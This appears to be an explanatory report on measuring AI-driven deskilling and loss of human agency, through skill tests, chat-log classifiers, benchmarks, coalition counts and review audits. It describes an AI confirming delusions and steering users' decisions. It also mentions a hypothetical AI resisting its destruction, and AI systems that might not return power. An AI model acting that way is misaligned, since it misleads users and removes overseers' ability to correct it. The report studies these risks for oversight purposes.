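These surveys cover general skills, so they would not detect doctors getting worse at finding polyps. For some occupations, existing quality records could measure such changes. Pedersen and colleagues took their data from Norway's national endoscopy registry, which routinely records whether a doctor found a polyp. If clinics switched the software off on randomly chosen days, the registry would provide detection rates with and without AI every year. This raises an ethical problem, because doctors might miss growths in some patients examined on the days without AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Testing doctors on recorded examinations would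 avoid this risk to patients, although the doctors might concentrate harder than they do in routine work.

### Skills that nobody needs any more

One objection to this testing is that losing an obsolete skill harms nobody. Most adults would probably be better at multiplying in their heads if they had never owned a calculator, and few of them mind. On this view, a falling unassisted score may mean only that people have stopped spending time on something a machine does better.

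Rismanchian and colleagues answer that someone using a calculator still decides what to multiply and whether the answer makes sense, whereas someone who pastes a word problem into a chatbot can hand over all of the reasoning. They also say that calculators never caused a comparable loss of knowledge, but their study does not test this. The distinction explains why AI could affect more skills than calculators did. It does not show that all of those skills are worth keeping, and the objection is right that some are not.

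An indicator therefore needs a rule for choosing which skills to test. In Lenharo (2026), *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the information scientist Kevin Crowston hopes that awareness of deskilling will get people to think about which skills they want to keep and which they are willing to outsource. Four reasons for keeping a skill seem good enough to justify testing it.

People may need their unaided skills when AI is unavailable, and outages are not the only cause. Zhou's hospital tried polyp-detection software for three months, saw no improvement and stopped using it. A doctor who had come to depend on such a system elsewhere would struggle there. For this purpose, the average score may matter less than whether enough people can still do the job. A town, for example, needs several residents, not all of them, to be able to run the waterworks by hand.

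People may also need the skill to check what the AI has done. Partly for this reason, Shen and Tamkin tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts in their quiz. They left out writing code from memory, which they expect to matter less as AI tools spread. This reason for testing a skill could stop applying if separate software becomes better than people at catching a certain kind of error, because a person may then only need to know whether the result is what she wanted.

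Some skills are worth keeping because others build on them. Liu and colleagues used fractions partly because children who struggle with them tend to struggle with later mathematics. But this correlation may arise because the same children find all mathematics hard, so a skill should count as one of these skills only if teaching it has improved later learning.

Finally, people may value being able to do something themselves, even if a machine does it faster. A man may want to write his own wedding speech or talk to his wife's parents in their language. No test can establish which skills people value in this way, so the people whose skills are at stake have to say.

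Only some mental arithmetic is worth testing under these rules. Multiplying 347 by 86 in one's head meets almost none of them, although some people enjoy it. Noticing that a bill for £2,980 should have been about £300 easily qualifies, because people use this skill to catch mistyped numbers and wrong answers from chatbots. Testing only long multiplication would make a harmless loss look serious, while leaving out arithmetic altogether would miss any decline in people's ability to spot such errors.

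## Evidence from records of AI conversations

Skill tests measure how people manage once the AI is gone, but not what happens while they are using it. If a chatbot agrees with a man that his neighbours are spying on him, a reading or arithmetic test won't detect it, but the company that runs the chatbot has a record of the conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for signs that people might be losing agency. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and the other two also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

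### What counts as disempowerment in a chat

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might tell her that the site is scrubland when endangered species live there. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about. Or she might let it write her public comment because she is short of time, and the comment then argues for something she doesn't believe.

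This definition leaves out most of what skill tests measure. For example, it does not count someone as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS.

Transcripts rarely show what a person values or what she does afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about her illness. The potential exists even if the doctor acts entirely in the patient's interest.

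They also looked for four "amplifying factors", which may make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowerment themselves. Authority projection means treating the AI as a superior or definitive authority. Attachment is a strong emotional bond with the AI, and reliance means needing it to get through daily life. Vulnerability covers circumstances such as a mental health crisis or isolation.

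### How the classification works

The analysis had four steps:

1. The researchers drew 1,499,397 conversations at random from consumer use of Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025.
2. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with almost no bearing on disempowerment, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. About 7% remained, or 110,233 conversations.
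3. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, followed written instructions to rate each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for the three kinds of distortion and the four amplifying factors. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the user had acted on a false belief or regretted an action.
4. Opus described the behaviour in each conversation, software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. To protect privacy, the researchers read these summaries and not the conversations.

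The written instructions settle many questions that people could reasonably answer differently. For example, if Claude tells a user that a woman "definitely" wants him, that counts toward reality distortion, because Claude can't know it. Saying she *might* be interested does not count, nor does anything said in a role-play the user knows is fiction.

To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales. Users had shared these conversations with Anthropic by pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Opus's rating matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Separately, a check of Haiku's filter found that it removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

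That is reasonable agreement for such a subjective task, but it is a weak check on rare events. Opus found severe potential for reality distortion in roughly 1,140 conversations, about 1% of those it rated. If it wrongly gave that rating to one in every hundred harmless conversations, errors alone would produce nearly that many severe ratings. Fifty conversations are too few to rule out that error rate, and a check with only one human rater can't show how often two people would have disagreed.

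The results contain some visible errors. In the second most common pattern among conversations flagged for authority projection, users made Claude call *them* "Master", which is the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

### How common the patterns were

The rates below come mainly from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

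| | What "severe" means | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
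| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis or danger | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |
| Attachment | The user's identity is bound up with the AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | The user can't function without the AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to the AI completely | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Which distortion appears most common depends on the severity cut-off. Action distortion is the rarest of the three distortions at the severe level but the most common at the other two levels. A statistical office that published only severe cases would draw public attention to delusions, whereas including moderate cases would draw attention to people letting AI run their affairs. The office would have to choose the cut-off before seeing the figures.

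In the action cases, Claude often wrote complete messages for people to send to someone they were dating, including emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before replying. In the value cases, it called partners "toxic" or told users whether they had behaved well. Users generally asked for this and seldom objected. Some may have sensibly chosen to delegate, which is why the study uses the term "potential". All four amplifying factors made moderate or severe potential more likely.

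Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. (Anthropic's summary shows slightly higher figures.) In software development, which made up about 40% of use, the rate was below 1%. If many programmers switched to another company's product, Claude's overall rate would rise even if the remaining users' conversations stayed the same. An indicator should therefore give a separate rate for each topic.

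The timing of the sample matters for the same reason. In the June report of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that personal conversations rise from around 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. One week in December may not be typical, so an annual figure would need samples from throughout the year.

### Why the rate does not give a number of people

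Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 of them would show this potential.

The number of people affected depends on how the severe conversations are distributed among users. Suppose the chatbot has 33 million users, each of whom has three conversations a day. If severe conversations were spread randomly among users, about 19 million people, or 56% of users, would have at least one in a year. But if the same people had them every time they used the chatbot, about 25,000 people would be affected, or less than 0.1% of users.

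The true number is probably well below the higher figure, because Anthropic describes the typical cases as people who seek guidance repeatedly. The study did not link conversations by the same person, though, so its data can't narrow the range. It also counts a single question and an exchange of 200 messages as one conversation each. To build a population indicator, a company would have to sample users and then look at each one's conversations over several months.

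### What users thought, and what changed over time

People gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to other conversations, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. Approval was below average where users appeared to have acted against their values, but the researchers had identified many of those cases by looking for regret, so low ratings are unsurprising. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. A company that tracked only satisfaction scores would miss these cases or count them as successes.

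This could become worse if companies train models on what users like. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and is used to help train the assistant. They used it to choose among Claude's answers to 360 invented prompts designed to get the assistant to take over. Choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones, which suggests that the preference model neither pushes Claude toward such answers nor prevents them.

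The evidence on trends is weaker than that on levels because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. The researchers instead used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

Sharma and colleagues can't say why the rate rose. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the rate rose over several months, which does not fit a sudden change in the model's behaviour. People also talked more about high-risk topics, but the rate rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating it.

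Better models alone could produce such a rise. Suppose that users rate 1,000 conversations in the first year. In 400 of them, users complain about failed tasks, and 30 of the other 600 show disempowerment potential, so the rate is 3%. A year later, the model fails less often and users complain in only 100 conversations. If nothing else changes, 30 of the 700 rated conversations show disempowerment potential, and the rate rises to 4.3%.

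Some outside evidence makes it less likely that the rise is due entirely to changes in who rates Claude. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studied how often people treat chatbots as all-knowing authorities on personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. It found that this became more common between 2023 and 2026 in 68,000 prompts from public datasets, with similar trends in 140,000 prompts that 52 volunteers donated from their own histories. Treating a chatbot as an oracle is related to disempowerment potential but not the same, and 52 people willing to share their chats may not be typical.

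### What chat records add to surveys

Cheng and colleagues also found that people were often unaware of how much they used chatbots in this way, and were unhappy about it when they saw the analysis. A survey would have recorded their mistaken impression. Chat records also contain what the AI said. People who have been misinformed by a chatbot can't report that in a questionnaire, because they don't know it happened.

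Records can also capture rare events. If one person in a thousand had a chatbot confirm a delusion, a national poll of 1,000 people would include about one case. The Claude sample contained enough severe cases to sort them by type and describe each.

Researchers need surveys to reach people who don't use the product and to ask users whether they are glad they took the AI's advice. Surveys and conversation records are most useful when they cover the same people. For its June report, Anthropic linked about 9,700 users' survey answers to samples of their sessions, using methods meant to protect privacy. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) examined about 2,000 users and found that how they approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used it. In a similar study, researchers could, with users' permission, identify people who asked Claude to make a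 decision for them and ask them three months later whether they still agreed with it.

### What they leave out

Potential harm is far more common than visible harm. Of the 1.5 million conversations, about 7,200 had moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, but only about 720 contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief. The figures for action distortion were about 13,200 and 270. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements in this sample. They think these numbers are probably a minimum, since someone who regrets sending a message may never go back and tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but they had only a handful of real examples to test this part of the classifier on.

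Other consequences leave no trace in the chat. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users, most of whom used AI mainly for productivity, to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became somewhat less lonely and saw more people in person, and some described asking others for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. Their earlier chats would have looked like ordinary requests for help, and a classifier would have rated them harmless. Collective effects don't show up in individual chats either. In the example of the planning office flooded with AI-written objections, there may be nothing wrong with any single conversation.

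Claude's users may not represent the general population, since they chose Claude, and a different assistant might have answered them differently. Even the topics people discuss are hard to compare between companies, because published figures can measure different things even for ChatGPT alone. Guyot (2026), in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*, reports that nearly 15% of ChatGPT conversations involve life advice, while research cited by Zhao and colleagues puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. The categories differ, and the first figure counts conversations while the second counts messages. Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions so that other companies can apply the same definitions.

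Outsiders still can't check the results on the same conversations. Anthropic decides how long to keep the conversations, which of its models rates them and whether to publish anything. It did publish findings that reflect badly on its product, which is some reason to trust those findings. But a national indicator can't depend on a company continuing to do so, particularly one with an incentive to tune the classifier. Donated histories like those Cheng and colleagues collected avoid this problem, though at a much smaller scale, and governments may have legal routes to company data.

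### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic's Economic Index divides conversations into automation, where a person gives Claude a task and contributes little else, and augmentation, where the person learns something, works through a task in several rounds or gets feedback. According to PPC Land, augmentation made up 53% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, up from 52% three months earlier.

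Classifying a conversation as augmentation or automation does not show whether the user gained or lost agency. A request to translate a document is automation, but it takes nothing away from someone who never knew the language. If a woman sends a hundred messages asking whether her boyfriend is manipulating her, and accepts every verdict, her conversation could count as augmentation. Sharma and colleagues' classifier would probably flag her conversation but not the translation.

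The June survey found no sign that people who automate more feel worse off. They were more optimistic than other users about their pay and job security, and just as likely to say they were learning more with AI (68% of all respondents said this). Anthropic points out that the answers were self-reported, so people's skills could still be eroding. Only 12% of respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics.

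The report also describes how people increasingly give Claude long tasks to carry out by itself. Anthropic says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. This affects every measure taken from chats. A typical blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in an ordinary chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer tasks, but only a single prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent. A single prompt gives a classifier very little to analyze, and it lacks signs such as repeatedly asking "what should I do?" or expressing regret the next day. If the rate of worrying chats falls over the next few years, part of the reason may be that people are delegating more work and discussing it less in chats.

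### Scoring the assistant instead of the user

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, tested AI models without any real users. They had a language model write 3,000 messages from imaginary people, 500 for each of six kinds of behaviour, and sent them to 20 models. Another model then marked each answer out of ten by deducting points for listed faults. The average scores, as a percentage of the maximum, were:

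| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Respecting the user's values, even odd ones | 41.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 38.7% |
| Declining to act as a partner or personal adviser | 37.2% |
| Correcting misinformation | 30.7% |
| Helping the user learn instead of giving the answer | 30.5% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 12.8% |

Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values, such as a preference for palindromic numbers over money. To check the marking, 468 people assessed 900 of the answers. The marking model's scores agreed moderately well with the people's average scores (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement), and better than individual people's scores agreed with each other (0.32). The low agreement among people suggests they have different ideas of what supporting agency means. An experienced user, for instance, may prefer a quick guess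 to a clarifying question.

A benchmark like this is cheap to repeat, and anyone with access to a model can run it, so it avoids some of the problems with company data. Newer models have replaced the 20 it tested, but the method would work on them too. It measures one possible cause of changes in agency, but the outcome also depends on how often people ask for the kind of help that could harm them. Suppose one assistant makes important decisions for users in 10% of the cases where they ask it to, and another does so in 2%. If people ask the first a million times a month and the second ten million times, the second will make twice as many decisions for users, despite its better score.

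## Counting who makes collective decisions

Surveys, skill tests and chat records each describe one person or one conversation at a time, so they can miss a change in who makes collective decisions. The five members of a regional health board might write well without AI, feel in control of their lives, and never ask a chatbot what to do about their marriages. If the ministry let a planning system choose which wards to close, the members' scores on these measures would stay the same, and so would their patients'. But the people of the region would no longer make that decision through the board.

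People can lose influence over collective decisions without anyone else gaining it. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of nations in an arms race that none of them wanted. Comparing who gained influence with who lost it would miss the problem, because every participant has lost some. Finding it requires looking at how groups reach their decisions.

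### RAND's model

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to count who makes collective decisions. Both work at RAND, an American policy research institute. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' conflicting preferences into one decision.

In that theory a coalition is any group of members. It is decisive if it gets its way whenever all its members want the same thing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

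- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or which groups can settle a matter
- the size of the minimal coalitions, or how few members it takes
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, or how many of those members are people and how many are AI systems

Any three members of a five-seat committee can carry a majority vote. Sixteen coalitions are decisive, but only the ten with exactly three members are minimal, since a larger coalition could lose a member and still win. The table shows what happens to those ten as AI systems take over seats.

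| AI seats | Only people | Mixed | Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When AI holds two of the five seats, the AI members can't carry a vote without a person's support, and the three people can win by themselves only if they all agree. With three AI seats, the AI members can win by themselves if they all agree, and the two people can't win without AI support. The first AI seat removes six of the ten all-human coalitions of three, a larger effect than one seat in five would suggest.

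The table treats AI members as separate voters, although two that run on the same model may nearly always vote alike. Suppose they always do, and the three people on the committee vote independently, each equally likely to vote either way. The AI pair is then on the winning side in seven votes out of eight, and each person in five out of eight. A useful count would therefore record which model each AI member runs on.

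In the model, human influence can fall in three ways. The first is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If software replaces two members of an all-human committee and nobody fills their seats, two people can make decisions that used to require three. Every coalition is still human, so only the size metric changes.

AI enfranchisement means that AI systems join the deciding group. If two AI members join a group of five people, a majority rises from three votes to four. Three people who agree then need another vote, while two people can win if both AI members vote with them.

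The third route is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options people choose from. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three routes because people don't know about the options they never saw. If a system cuts 40 grant applications to five before an all-human committee meets, the committee's ten minimal coalitions stay the same. Analysts will see the loss of agenda control only if they treat the screening as a separate decision, in which the system is a minimal coalition of one. Showing the committee a random sample of the rejected applications each year would give some idea of how often members would have chosen one of them.

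The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a society is from this point. However, the condition describes how concentrated power is, not who holds it. A human dictator meets it as a minimal coalition of one, and so does a jury that must be unanimous, since its only minimal coalition is the whole jury. Boudreaux has in mind an end state where the AI systems are in control, so anyone monitoring the distance to it would have to track who is in the coalitions as well as how many there are.

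### A real board with an AI member

Samruk-Kazyna is Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, with the government as its only shareholder. In October 2025 it presented an AI system called SKAI as a "digital independent member" of its board with voting rights, according to its *First in the Region* (2025). Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists seven people and SKAI as members, with the prime minister as chair.

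If a decision takes five of the eight votes, the board has 56 minimal coalitions. Of these, 21 contain only people and 35 include SKAI. Each of the seven people also belongs to 35. Leaving aside any casting vote, SKAI therefore formally has as much voting power as the prime minister.

SKAI's position could be weaker or stronger than that. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, a law firm's advice to investors, points out that Kazakh company law allows only natural persons to sit on a board. SKAI also depends on people to upload its materials, set up its part in meetings and perhaps sign its absentee ballots. Whoever does this might in effect have a second vote. But SKAI also informs the board by analysing the fund's internal documents and its board decisions since 2008, so it could sway the other seven members even if its own vote never mattered.

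Counting seats misses that kind of influence. On a parole board, for example, people might hold all five seats but approve whatever an AI system recommends. All ten minimal coalitions would be human for as long as people kept the seats, yet a different recommendation would produce a different decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which people keep their formal authority after losing their effective influence.

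Boudreaux's own list of warning signs goes beyond seats to include how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks one system handles. As of June 2026, RAND was still developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

### Proposals for culture, companies and whole populations

Coalitions can be counted only where a body has members and a rule for deciding, and humanity as a whole has neither. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's goals as emerging from billions of people and countless institutions, through culture, markets and other processes. Other proposals try to measure influence within these processes.

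Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, is concerned with culture, because people whose tastes and values have shifted may not feel that they have lost anything. His Cultural Human Influence Index is a weighted sum of four parts, each running from 0 to 1, with weights that citizens' assemblies would set:

| Part | Formula | What the symbols stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 − Σ(α × A) | A is the AI-generated share of people's attention in a field such as music, and α is the field's weight |
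| Selection | Σ(r × H) / Σr | H is the share of a channel's choices about what to show that have meaningful human oversight, and r is the channel's reach |
| Participation | P / (P + M) | P is social time spent with people, and M is social time spent with AI |
| Diversity | S / B, up to a maximum of 1 | S is the variety of AI-generated culture, and B is the variety of human culture in the same place |

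The participation formula can mislead because it is a ratio. If a woman spends 20 hours a week with other people and starts talking to a chatbot for another five, her score drops from 1 to 0.8, even though she sees her friends as much as before. Someone who cuts her time with people from 20 hours to ten and talks to a chatbot for two and a half also scores 0.8. Publishing the hours themselves would distinguish the two cases.

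*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index of power between groups of people rather than between people and AI. The index would describe what one group, such as technology companies, can do to another, such as universities. It would cover the first group's resources (bases), how it uses them (means), which of the second group's actions it can affect (scope) and how strongly (degree). The paper gives no formula for a final score and would leave the choice of indicators to several rounds of expert consultation. The index could rise sharply even if people still made every important decision, because those people might be a few executives.

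The most mathematical proposal comes from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They designed it as a goal for AI systems to pursue, but it also defines a population's power. It starts from C, a person's chance of reaching a given goal, reduced for any delay. The next two steps are:

individual power: I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over all the goals she might have

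aggregate power: P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I), summed over all people

The parameter ζ gives extra weight to reliability, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. Someone who is certain to reach whichever of eight goals she picks has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. If she would succeed only half the time, each goal counts for 0.5² = 1/4, so she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

The parameter ξ controls how much inequality lowers the aggregate. With ξ at 1, two people who have 3 bits each have an aggregate power of 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the aggregate is about 0.9, although their bits still add up to 6. The formula therefore doesn't hide people who have lost nearly everything, as a national average can. But it also gives larger populations lower scores. If everyone in two countries has the same power, a country with ten times as many people scores 3.3 bits lower, so a statistical office would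 have to correct for population.

The aggregate depends only on individual powers, so it is a limited measure of collective agency. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could instead define a group's power by the shared goals its members can reach together. That definition would suit a trade union or a town better, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the population.

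The formula also counts power that people have only because an AI system is helping them. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a system that follows their objective will probably let people pause it but stop them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. People's measured power would then be high even though they could not get rid of the system. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume there is a small chance that it will start acting randomly or harmfully, which would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it.

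None of these three proposals includes population data. Sahoo and Kim and colleagues offer designs, and Heitzig and Potham leave estimation to a later paper. Moon and Boudreaux likewise offer a model, not a data series. The website *Tracking AI Influence* is more practical. It is a dashboard with three panels for key indicators and a news feed, built to show AI's growing influence on the economy, culture and the state.

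### Why more AI does not have to mean less human influence

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a LessWrong post, points out that many proposed metrics for disempowerment don't separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones, and that many people would take a rise in AI use as good news. The example of the two shopkeepers with leases illustrated the same problem.

The objection applies directly to a dashboard of AI's influence and to the production part of Sahoo's index, which falls whenever people listen to more AI-generated music, even if amateurs made the music with great care. It also applies to the coalition count if people deliberately gave an AI system its seat and are glad of its vote. Sahoo accepts a version of the objection, noting that a community could decide democratically to embrace AI-made culture and that its score would fall as a result.

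Adoption figures are still useful because they put an upper limit on some effects. If AI plays a part in only 2% of a country's planning decisions, officials can't be rubber-stamping its recommendations in more than 2%. Researchers can also use the figures to decide where to look. The post recommends also interviewing people who use AI in a given sector, and suggests checking whether they can predict what the system will do. For example, an interviewer could ask a planning officer how a recommendation would change if the building were two storeys lower.

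The post also expresses caution about formal measures of power, since someone with a remote control for the universe isn't very powerful if they don't know what the buttons do. Heitzig and Potham's metric partly addresses this problem because it estimates what people would achieve given the mistakes they make, and in their model, adding options eventually lowers a person's power. How well the metric addresses the problem is limited by its model of human behaviour.

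### Telling review from rubber-stamping

Because of this objection, analysts need to know whether people who approve AI recommendations are really judging them. The easiest evidence to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject. An operator who never overrides a system known to make mistakes isn't reviewing its recommendations. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, compares the override rate with the system's measured error rate.

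A healthy override rate is weak evidence that human review works. If a system gets 50 of 1,000 benefit claims wrong and an official overrides it 50 times, her override rate matches the system's error rate. But if she caught only ten of the errors and reversed 40 correct decisions, there are now 80 wrong decisions instead of 50. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading individual cases alongside the rates. Sahoo's index counts human oversight as meaningful only if the override rate exceeds a set minimum, so careful reviewers of a very accurate system could fail that test.

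People don't necessarily defer more as they get used to a system. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a randomised trial with a sample of 1,891 in which giving judges a computer-generated risk assessment had no detectable effect. Another study found that such recommendations had less influence over time. Judges are unusually independent, though, and a risk score is easier to ignore than a complete, well-argued draft decision.

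Override rates are far more informative when people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted assessments, they moved their estimate to the AI's side of an important cut-off. The advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Without the first estimates, all 67 would have looked like independent agreement with the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the human judgement first, asking reviewers to give reasons when they agree with the AI, and auditing a sample of those agreements.

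Very short review times are a useful warning sign. If a competent official needs 20 minutes to check a file and the median review takes 40 seconds, at least half the files are not being checked properly. Long reviews are harder to interpret, since a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else. A better measure is whether the reviewer opened the evidence that would have exposed a mistake.

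An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) supports this. Reviewers checked briefs, 30% of which contained errors. When the instructions gave the error rate as 3%, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, reviewers looked something up in every review and no wrong figure reached the client. Across the whole experiment, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that reviewers' beliefs about a system's accuracy matter a great deal, so an auditor should ask how accurate reviewers think the system is.

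Skipping review is sometimes sensible. *Counting the Bandages* recommends that people who can tolerate an error rate of *q* first see about 3/*q* audited cases of the same kind without a mistake, which is roughly 300 cases for a rate of 1%. A public body that had done this could reasonably approve routine recommendations unread, and an indicator should distinguish it from a body that had stopped checking without such evidence.

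The most direct test, which the LessWrong post also proposes, is to send reviewers planted examples they should reject. If officials catch 45 of 50 planted errors one year and 20 of 50 the next, their oversight has weakened, whatever their override rate. The organisers need a way to withdraw the planted cases before anyone acts on them. They also have to keep the cases rare, because people are more likely to miss things they seldom find, so a test full of errors would make reviewers look more alert than they normally are.

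A commenter on the post adds that planted errors tend to be ones that somebody expected and could easily construct. The test may also miss failures that happen after someone notices an error. An official may spot a mistake but keep quiet for fear of liability, or report it to a department that takes months to respond. The test should therefore follow each planted case until someone corrects it.

Researchers can't use planted errors for questions with no correct answer, such as whether a town should build flats or keep a park, but they could give the same file to many practice panels and randomly vary which option the AI recommends. If 80% of panels choose the flats when the AI recommends them and 30% do when it recommends the park, the recommendation changes the share choosing flats by 50 percentage points. Some of that effect may be legitimate persuasion. To test how much of it depends on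 the arguments, researchers could give some panels the recommendation with no reasons, or with obviously poor ones.

### Whether people could take a decision back

People lose much less agency by delegating a decision if they can take it back. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and ways of deliberating. According to Boudreaux, they might fail because AI systems in control might not give power back, people might have lost the skills, or removing the systems from many connected processes could be too costly.

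Legal power to reverse a delegation is the easiest part to check. On a five-seat committee with three AI members, the human members can't remove the AI members if removal takes a majority of the committee. But people can still remove them if a parliament or a group of shareholders appoints the committee. The government elects Samruk-Kazyna's directors for terms of up to three years, so people can remove SKAI regardless of how the board votes. The coalition count should therefore include both the body and whoever can change its membership and rules.

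Testing whether people can still make decisions without AI requires a drill. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests recording how long it takes to halt a system in exercises and how well reviewers catch planted faults unaided. A public authority must also keep making decisions after it halts the system. To test this, a housing office could process a random tenth of its applications without AI for two weeks while auditors record the backlog, the error rate and how many staff know what to do. Using a small share limits the harm to applicants.

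Such drills would also replace some guesswork about how fast institutions lose capacity. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), also by Sahoo, models how many years institutions have before that loss becomes irreversible. It assumes that capacity erodes by 8% a year, so an office would lose more than half of its capacity within nine years. Sahoo bases the figure on research that found a 5–15% loss of knowledge during outsourcing and a 10–15% monthly loss of skill when people relied on AI. The monthly loss is far faster than 8% a year, so the right rate for any particular office is uncertain. Two or three annual drills in the same offices would give an estimate of their rate.

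An office can pass its drill and still be unable to go back to working by hand. If every other office, supplier and applicant has adapted to decisions that take minutes, an office that goes back to taking weeks will face complaints and lose staff, however competent they are. Drills in single offices can't measure this, because the rest of the system keeps running at full speed. To measure it, a region or a whole sector would have to switch off its AI systems together for a few days, which is expensive. So far, the closest substitute is to study large unplanned outages.

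## Combining the measures into an index

The measures come in different units. A skill test gives a score out of 100, a survey gives an answer on a short scale, a chat classifier gives a rate per thousand conversations, and a coalition count gives the number of groups that can carry a vote. To combine some of these into one figure, a statistical office has to choose indicators, put them on a common scale, weight them, combine them, and test how much the result depends on those choices. Researchers have built indices of women's empowerment this way since the 1990s and have had to revise them several times.

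### The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index

Feed the Future, an American aid initiative for agriculture, commissioned the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index to find out whether the initiative's work gave women more say. Alkire, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues built the index from interviews with a man and a woman in the same household, and piloted it in Bangladesh, Guatemala and Uganda in late 2011 (*The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index*, 2013). The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) led much of the work. According to IFPRI's *Women's Empowerment Measurement Tools Reference Guide* (2025), 280 organisations in 69 countries have used the original index.

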